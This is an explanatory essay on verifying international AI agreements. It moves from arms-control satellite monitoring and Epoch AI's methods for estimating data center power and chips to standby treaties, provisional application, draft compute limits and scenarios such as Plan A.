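Soviet leaders still refused on-site inspection in May 1972, when they signed their first agreements with the United States limiting strategic arms. One restricted defenses against missiles, and the other froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Negotiators limited launchers because satellites could count them. A missile silo, for example, is a large concrete shaft that takes months to build. Satellites can't see how many spare missiles are in a warehouse or how many warheads each missile carries.

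In both agreements, each government promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to deliberately hide things from them. Without these promises, either side could have blinded satellites or put roofs over its silos, and the limits would have been impossible to check. The Soviet Union later complained when American crews put large shelters over silos they were upgrading. Both governments had reason to make these promises because they depended on satellites, though the United States did not officially admit to having photographic ones until 1978.

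Because the launcher agreement relied on satellites for monitoring, it left out whatever they couldn't count. It did not limit warheads, and both countries kept adding more to each missile.

The satellites had been working for almost 12 years before the agreements, so their capability does not explain most of the wait. Soviet leaders wanted to catch up in missiles first.

### The Chinese missile silos of 2021

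By 2021 private researchers could do some of this work with images they bought. Decker Eveleth, working with the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, knew that China had put inflatable domes over silos under construction at a missile training site. He searched commercial images of China's northern deserts for similar domes and found them near Yumen, spaced about three kilometers apart in a grid. He and Jeffrey Lewis counted 119 construction sites, and *The Washington Post* reported the discovery on June 30.

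In July, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field, near Hami, with room for about 110 silos. In August, Roderick Lee of the US Air Force's Air University identified a third, in Inner Mongolia.

The State Department called the buildup concerning. US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces, said the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along. The Pentagon confirmed the three fields in its annual report that November. China's government did not explain the construction, and some Chinese media suggested the Yumen site was a wind farm.

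The discovery did not stop the work. Outsiders had counted the silos but could not see inside them, so they did not know how many would hold missiles. China could have planned to move a few missiles among many silos to confuse an attacker. More than four years after the count, in December 2025, the Pentagon estimated that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of them.

### Estimating a data center's power and chips

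Researchers now use similar methods on data centers. Epoch AI, a research organization, publishes estimates for 96 AI data centers with a combined computing load of up to 15.1 gigawatts, more than New York City's peak electricity demand. Its *Methodology* explains how it makes the estimates.

1. **Find the site.** Researchers start with company announcements, news, social media and satellite images.
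2. **Identify the building.** AI data centers usually have cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse of the same size lacks this combination.
3. **Estimate the power.** Researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans. They multiply the number of units by the heat that each can remove, then divide by an allowance for heat from sources other than the computers.
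4. **Estimate the chips.** If the owner has not disclosed its chips, researchers infer the likely type from sales records and the date the building opened. They divide the building's computing power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.
5. **Cross-check.** Researchers compare the result with permits, company statements and other images.

At a Google site in Omaha, an estimate based on seven cooling towers with two large fans each came to 210.5 megawatts of cooling, close to the figure of about 212 megawatts calculated from the water flow listed in a permit. Estimates do not always agree so closely. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

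An estimate of a data center's power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the estimate is 100 megawatts, the true figure is probably between 71 and 140. Computing capacity is harder to estimate because researchers also have to infer which chips the data center uses.

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia illustrates both the method and its uncertainty. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The northern zone has far fewer cooling towers, so it probably doesn't house powerful AI chips. The other two zones have four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing. Vapor above a cooling tower and colored "ghosts" around moving fans are signs that buildings are operating.

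Cottier and Bye estimate that the three working buildings have computing capacity equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for comparing AI hardware. Their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the top is almost four times the bottom. The estimate also depends partly on information that no satellite can provide. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, it uses a report that about 76% of the server racks in the area are occupied.

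### Gaps in coverage, especially in China

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in smaller or older sites, which Epoch gives lower priority, so the uncovered share does not measure how much capacity anyone has hidden.

Coverage of China is thinner. In September, only three of the database's 86 sites were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, the commercial analysts Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) track more than 1,000 Chinese data centers of all kinds, with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. They note that published estimates of China's total differ by a factor of 15. But Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Outsiders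 may therefore know the largest Chinese sites much better than the total.

American local governments often put data center permits online, including blueprints and the number of generators. China can therefore learn a lot about American data centers without spies, while American researchers find fewer documents about Chinese ones.

### What AI adds to the search

AI can search far more images than human analysts. In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri trained an AI system to find air defense missile sites in southeastern China. It cut the search from 60 hours to 42 minutes and roughly matched a human expert's 90% accuracy. Those sites have a distinctive layout, so they are easier to find than a disguised data center.

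In a 2025 test, Joshua Clymer's AI system found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Four sites are too few to measure the system's performance below 10 megawatts precisely.

False alarms can also be a problem when the target is rare. Suppose a country has 200,000 large buildings, ten of which are secret data centers. A system that finds 90% of the secret sites and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would produce nine correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones. Analysts would need other evidence to narrow the list.

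AI can also translate local announcements and compare them with permits, job advertisements and company reports. Epoch AI already uses AI tools to find and search permit databases. At Horinger, a local government notice about a finished building revealed progress that was not obvious from images. There are fewer measured results for this use of AI than for image search.

### Whether a large AI project could stay hidden

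Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be very hard to keep secret, because rivals could easily observe the construction of its data centers through national technical means. They add that this monitoring wouldn't further threaten a country's security, since its rivals can already see the buildings.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone can reliably find secret data centers. They consider a state that splits a training run among 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly the power 5,500 American homes use, and could fit in an existing building. Even if splitting the work raised the cost by 30%, a government could afford it.

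Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how visibility falls with size. The table assumes that nobody tries to hide the site.

| Capacity in H100 chips | Power | Visible signs | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | With difficulty |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | Probably not |

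Koopmanschap and Barten think we cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger size would be difficult to hide. Some large sites are inconspicuous even when no one tries to disguise them. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

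Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judge that a secret data center is more likely to be underground or disguised on land than on the seabed, partly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs.

Part of this disagreement comes from considering different projects. Katzke and Futerman have in mind a race to build the most advanced AI, which currently requires ever larger sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Scher and Thiergart are concerned with reaching a fixed level of capability, which takes less computing and power over time. They cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to about a third each year, and that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If both trends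 continued for two years, a project that needs 100 megawatts today would then need about 4.

A secret project under a ban may be closer to the second case, because it would only have to pass whatever level the agreement was meant to prevent, not outgrow open competitors.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory. Fewer than 20 plants make advanced AI chips, and tracking the chips would avoid inspecting thousands of data centers that have no such chips. Without Chinese consent, the United States and its partners could trace many of the chips made in Taiwan and South Korea, but not those made in China. They would also have to find chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million existing chips may be unaccounted for, enough for a very large secret project.

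Other intelligence could help find data centers. For example, Baker and colleagues suggest checking suppliers' records, since these facilities need many specialized parts besides chips.

Three kinds of evidence could settle much of the dispute. Researchers could search for data centers in a region where officials already know every site from electricity records, then repeat the search after a team disguised some of them. If they still found nearly all the sites with 5,000 chips, Scher and Thiergart's main objection would be much weaker. AI developers could show whether training across 20 distant sites works at full scale. Better chip records could show how much hardware is left for a secret project.

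Finding every data center would not reveal what happens inside them. One used to train a forbidden model may look exactly like one used to answer customers' questions, and Epoch AI often can't tell which company is renting the chips. Checking what the chips are running usually requires the other side's cooperation, such as letting inspectors install network taps.

Governments could limit something that satellites can count, such as large data centers, as the 1972 agreement limited missile launchers. This would be quicker to verify than a rule about training, but developers could get more dangerous capabilities from each permitted data center, much as the superpowers put more warheads on each permitted missile.

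### What one side can do with its knowledge

One-sided monitoring can reassure a government that its rival is weaker than it feared, as American satellite pictures of the Soviet Union did in 1961. China's Horinger data center has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center. Knowing this may make American leaders less worried about falling behind, but it could also lead Chinese leaders to build faster.

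A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a secret project had one existed. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States would stop racing if the risk from China fell from 20% to below 10%. If that 20% is the chance that China already has a secret project, an unsuccessful search would lower it enough only if the search had more than a 56% chance of finding such a project.

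Monitoring can deter a violation if it gives the other side time to respond. Huawei began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was operating 20 months later. A rival that noticed the clearing would have had more time to respond than the 12-month window at the start of Gan's model. But Epoch AI assumes that installing servers in a finished building there takes only three months, so a stock of empty buildings would greatly shorten the warning.

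Discovering a violation doesn't force the other side to comply. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defenses did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989, under Gorbachev. The decision to dismantle it still depended on political will in Moscow.

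Revealing satellite evidence to the other side can also teach it how to hide. In 1995 American diplomats showed Indian officials evidence of preparations for a nuclear test, and India held off. When India prepared again in 1998, its engineers did much of the work at night and hid it from satellites, and the tests surprised American intelligence.

### Why public evidence persuades, and what weakens it

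Governments can rarely publish their best intelligence without revealing how they got it, so other countries have to take their word for it. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented intercepted conversations and satellite pictures to the UN Security Council as proof that Iraq had banned weapons. Several governments were not convinced, and the main claims turned out to be wrong. By contrast, any government or newspaper could check the claims about the Chinese silos by buying images of the same desert.

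Public images can also expose exaggeration. SpaceX's Colossus 2 appeared to have only 350 megawatts of cooling when its owner claimed a capacity of 1 gigawatt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports mismatches between company announcements and visible construction at an earlier Colossus site and at a data center in the United Arab Emirates. Governments that relied on such announcements might race against data centers that did not yet work.

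Publicizing a violation can weaken an agreement. A government that confronts a rival privately gives it a chance to stop without humiliation, while a public accusation may make both leaders less willing to compromise. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, argues that publicizing one state's violation can also lead others to expect widespread cheating and to cheat themselves.

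Forged images could make the public distrust real ones. After a missile destroyed a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014, Russia's defense ministry published satellite images that it said implicated Ukraine. Independent investigators compared them with commercial images and concluded that the ministry had given false dates. In 2021, researchers led by Bo Zhao at the University of Washington used AI to make realistic satellite images of city neighborhoods that do not exist. Comparing images from several companies is a good defense because a forger would have to deceive or corrupt all of them.

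This defense depends on access to the images, which governments and companies can restrict. In 2001 the US government bought exclusive rights to a leading commercial satellite's images of the war zone in Afghanistan. In March 2025 it temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to an American government service that provides commercial satellite images.

Epoch AI gets its most detailed images from private suppliers such as Vantor and Airbus. It also uses free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, which are detailed enough to show cleared land and new buildings. If the private suppliers stopped selling pictures of a country's data centers, outsiders could still watch construction, but they could no longer count the fans to estimate how much computing power was inside.

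## Agreements and institutions prepared in advance

Satellites rarely show what a data center's chips are doing, so two governments usually need each other's cooperation to find out. They could do much of the slow work of arranging this cooperation before either has decided it wants an agreement in force.

### The parts of a standby agreement

Governments negotiate and prepare a standby agreement in advance, and it takes effect when a stated condition is met. One between the United States and China might have four parts.

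1. **Trigger.** Tests show that an AI model can replace a company's human researchers.
2. **Agreed measures.** Both countries stop training runs above a set size for 90 days and admit inspectors.
3. **Prepared staff and equipment.** The inspectors already have visas, training and devices that both governments have tested.
4. **Prior legal authority.** Both legislatures have approved the measures, and officials have the power to make companies comply.

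A contingency plan may contain the same measures as an agreement prepared in advance, but somebody still has to approve it after the crisis begins. For example, the United States and China have only a plan if the Senate still has to vote before Chinese inspectors can enter a data center in Texas.

Both rivals still have to accept a standby agreement. They may find this easier while its burdens are hypothetical and neither knows who will be ahead when it takes effect. But officials also tend to postpone work that a crisis hasn't made urgent.

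### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has a working monitoring network even though it is not in force. In November 1996, two months after the treaty opened for signature, the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission by resolution, so they did not have to wait for ratification.

The commission's staff in Vienna have since built most of a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Some stations monitor the ground, oceans and air for explosions, and others collect traces of radioactive material. The staff certified the first stations in 2000 and had certified more than 300 facilities by the mid-2020s.

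The commission therefore finished most of the testing, purchasing and training without the treaty in force, but it could not supply the treaty's legal authority. Nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force, so inspectors have only held practice exercises, including a large one in Jordan in 2014. Governments can also withhold data. In August 2019, several Russian stations stopped transmitting after an explosion at a Russian military test range released radiation. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary.

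An AI commission could similarly train inspectors, test equipment and keep a register of chips before any treaty took effect. Installing devices inside data centers would be harder than setting up seismic stations far from test sites, because a tap on a company's network reveals much more.

### Applying a treaty before it enters into force

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states apply a treaty, or part of one, provisionally if the treaty allows it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. A state can normally stop by telling the others that it does not intend to join the treaty. The practice is older than the convention. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, provisionally for 47 years.

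Provisional application can also be fast. On August 21, 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes and under pressure from Russia, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on September 14 and promised to apply it at once. Inspectors arrived on October 1, two weeks before the convention took effect for Syria and less than six weeks after the attack.

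The inspectors could move quickly because their organization had existed since 1997, and this shortened the adoption lag. But Syria made false declarations and kept some of its chemical weapons, and UN-backed investigators held its government responsible for another sarin attack in 2017.

Negotiators could write an AI treaty so that trial inspections and exchanges of test data begin on signature, not after ratification as in the 1974 nuclear testing treaty. But this early start, known as provisional application, does not give an American president new powers at home, so some measures would still have to wait for Congress.

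### Promised troops that did not come

In the early 1990s the United Nations asked governments to list troops they could provide for peacekeeping at short notice. By May 1994, 19 governments had done so. On May 17, almost six weeks after the genocide in Rwanda began, the Security Council authorized a force of 5,500. None of the 19 agreed to contribute, as Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali reported the following January. The genocide killed at least half a million people and ended in July, months before the force reached full strength.

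The standby arrangements had identified troops but left each government free to refuse any mission. An argument between the UN and the Pentagon over leasing armored vehicles added weeks to the delay, but the main cause of failure was a lack of political will.

A government would have more reason to honor an AI agreement that protected its own country than to risk its soldiers in Rwanda, but also more reason to cheat. Either way, a promise to consider inspections when the time comes would be worth little. A stronger promise would oblige the government to admit inspectors unless it publicly withdrew from the agreement.

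### The hotline of 1963

A crisis can create political will quickly. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, officials in Washington needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. American strategists had already suggested a direct line, but neither government had built one. The two governments agreed to create it on June 20, 1963, less than eight months after the crisis ended, and it began working on August 30.

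The hotline used ordinary teletype machines, which print messages typed elsewhere. The two sides encrypted the messages with commercial Norwegian equipment, so neither had to show the other its secret cipher machines. The technology already existed and no legislature had to be persuaded, so the main obstacle was the leaders' reluctance, which the crisis removed. Even so, the hotline came too late for the crisis that inspired it, and a verifier would need far more work after leaders changed their minds.

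A direct line between governments does not guarantee that anyone will answer. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, note that American calls to Beijing went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and a 2001 aircraft collision. A separate defense line requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Karson and Koh recommend a civilian channel for AI incidents that technical staff use routinely, so that it is familiar before an emergency. The channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 could work this way, but only if they settle who will staff it.

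### AI mechanisms that need an early start

Scher and Thiergart list the verification mechanisms that governments could not produce quickly even if they suddenly wanted them.

| Mechanism | Lead time | Reason to start early |
|---|---|---|
| Secure processors added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Engineers must design, test and install them |
| New AI chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years | The new chips must replace most of the old ones |
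| Chips that can run models but not practically train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production | The idea may prove impossible |
| A data center that both sides trust | Possibly years of joint work | Any supplier could have planted a hidden weakness |
| Registers of existing chips and factory output | No estimate | Owners keep reselling and moving chips |
| Protection of model weights against the most capable states | Possibly many years | Nobody can monitor every copy of a stolen model |

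A government can begin some of this alone by registering the chips on its territory and helping its companies protect their models. Scher and Thiergart also suggest tax incentives for universities and small firms to move their chips into large data centers, so inspectors would have fewer places to visit. They advise against putting AI data centers on sensitive military sites, where a government would be much less willing to admit foreign inspectors.

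Early research can also affect whether leaders want an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that it can lower the costs and ease the security worries that discourage them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends creating a partial monitoring system early, together with the legal powers to fill its gaps once leaders decide to act. Such a system would resemble the test ban commission, but with the authority that the commission lacks.

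### A draft treaty and Plan A

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that leaders could adopt when they are ready. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the number of basic calculations (FLOP) used to train a model.

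| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |

The draft would also ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. If each chip performs 10^15 useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the upper limit. Further rules would restrict research into better training methods, because limits on computing alone would not stop models from improving.

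Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and include a staged path toward one. Their text would save negotiators some drafting time, but no government has approved any of it.

*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and the world pauses new training runs while existing models keep serving users. Governments then negotiate lasting rules. When training resumes, companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

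Pausing first gives the slow stages of adoption time to finish while dangerous capabilities are not advancing much. The governments would also take control of the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centers that both sides can audit. According to *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander 2026), the AI Futures Project expects the governments to find about 98.5% of existing chips, and thinks a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare, so governments could shorten the pause by starting now.

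Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the people who proposed Plan A individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening, and estimate a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. The forum essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan makes research visible but leaves governments to bargain later over which training practices to ban. As a standby agreement, the plan therefore prepares inspections without settling all the measures that inspectors would check.

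### If-then commitments and the employees' letter

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated step if an AI model reaches a stated capability. Several companies have made such promises in their safety policies. In May 2025 Anthropic was not sure that Claude Opus 4 would substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

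Anthropic could move quickly because it had prepared the safeguards and didn't need a rival's consent. But a company that decides for itself whether its trigger has been met can also interpret the trigger in its own favor or rewrite the policy. Two governments could make similar promises to each other, but they would have to agree on the tests and on who runs them.

The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks for tools to slow AI development, not for a slowdown now. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that asking only for the tools allowed people to sign even if they doubted that the time to act had come. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants the companies to start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

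| Preparation | Adoption stages it could complete beforehand | Work left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart's early mechanisms | Much of the testing and purchasing, if governments pay and rivals take part | Authorization, domestic approval and routine use |
| The draft treaty | None, though it shortens negotiations | All five stages |
| Plan A | None as a document; its monitoring program could complete testing and purchasing | Domestic approval, and agreement on what to ban |
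| If-then commitments | Domestic approval, if legislatures write them into law | Joint testing, purchase and authorization |
| The employees' letter | None by itself; the effort it requests could complete much of the testing | Everything that needs official approval |

### What two prepared stages would save

In the earlier invented example, testing takes 12 months, purchase 6, authorization 9, legislative approval 12 and training 3. The slower government completes these steps one after another, while the faster one overlaps legislative approval with purchase and authorization.

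| Stages both governments finish in advance | Faster government | Slower government | Coordination possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 months | 42 months | Month 42 |
| Testing and legislative approval | 18 months | 18 months | Month 18 |
| Testing and authorization | 15 months | 21 months | Month 21 |
| Purchase and authorization | 27 months | 27 months | Month 27 |

Finishing the testing and legislative approval in advance saves 24 months. Harm becomes possible at month 14, so defenses would have to hold off the fastest attacker for 4 months instead of 28. If the governments also prepared the authorization, coordination would become possible at month 9, before harm does.

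These savings are somewhat optimistic. The verifier first works at month 0, so before then the governments can test only its components and earlier versions. If they needed 6 more months to test the final version, they would be ready at month 24 with two stages prepared, or month 15 with three. The calculation also assumes that the trigger comes by month 0.

### Disputed and late triggers

Governments may disagree about whether the trigger has occurred. Suppose each of two governments has an 80% chance of recognizing a real trigger in time and a 5% chance of declaring a false one, independently of the other. If both must agree before the measures start, the chance of responding is 64% for a real trigger and 0.25% for a false one. If either can start the measures alone, the chances rise to 96% and about 10%.

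The agreement could therefore let either government start measures that are easy to carry out and reverse, such as extra inspections, but require both to approve a shutdown. A similar problem arises when a monitoring device reports a violation. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends testing the system to learn what causes false alarms. The two sides would also agree beforehand on how the host will disclose more information, step by step, until they can tell an error from deliberate cheating.

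A trigger can also come too late, because a company may discover a dangerous capability only after it has trained the model. If 18 months of work remain after the trigger, it has to come at least 18 months before the deadline, and with automated AI research forecast for 2027, that date has probably passed. Governments could still prepare cruder measures that start within days, such as halting large training runs and sending inspectors. They could also use a calendar date as the trigger, so that measures begin automatically unless both governments postpone them. An early date would leave less room for argument, but it might impose restrictions before there was any danger.

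### Rules written for the wrong technology

The test ban network remains effective because the physics of explosions does not change, but AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the draft treaty's upper limit. If the computing needed falls by two-thirds each year, developers could train an equally capable model within the limit after about 15 months.

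Scher and colleagues would let the coalition change the limits during negotiations or after the treaty took effect. But if both leading powers had to approve each change, either could block a necessary one. Negotiators could reverse the default by having the limit fall each year unless both agreed to keep it. Such a schedule would handle steady progress, but not a new method that made total computing a poor measure of danger. Chip registers, trained inspectors and trusted test sites would remain useful under many rules, so they are safer to prepare early than a precise threshold.

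### Outside plans and official approval

Even an excellent plan written by a nonprofit may go unused in a crisis. Officials would first have to approve it, sign contracts and train staff, which might take as long as writing their own plan. Friedman points out that outside experts can make up for a government's lack of technical knowledge, but cannot provide legal authority or the ability to buy and run equipment.

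This objection largely holds for documents, and the best answer is to involve officials early. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that the US government's AI testing center, CAISI, lead a consortium with industry to build and deploy verification technology. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) suggests that the United States could regulate its own companies first and extend the rules abroad later. Officials would gain legal powers and practice without waiting for China. The rules would also slow Chinese companies somewhat, because the American models they could copy or steal would be less advanced.

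Friedman favors a gradual approach, with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that governments can reverse. Rivals could combine this with a standby agreement by starting small inspections now and keeping larger measures in reserve.

### Abuse of emergency powers

A government that already has legal authority to close data centers could be tempted to use it against a political opponent or a company it dislikes. Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. In November 1979 President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran, and later presidents renewed it for decades.

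Legislatures can reduce the danger by listing the permitted measures narrowly, letting companies appeal to a court, and making the powers expire unless lawmakers vote to renew them. They can also let a body that gains no power from the trigger decide whether it has been met. Courts and extra votes take time, so officials might act first and face review within days.

A reciprocal agreement adds another check if a leader who invokes it must also halt their own country's training runs and admit the rival's inspectors. The leader would then have a reason not to raise a false alarm. This check would fail if both leaders wanted the same excuse to control their AI companies.
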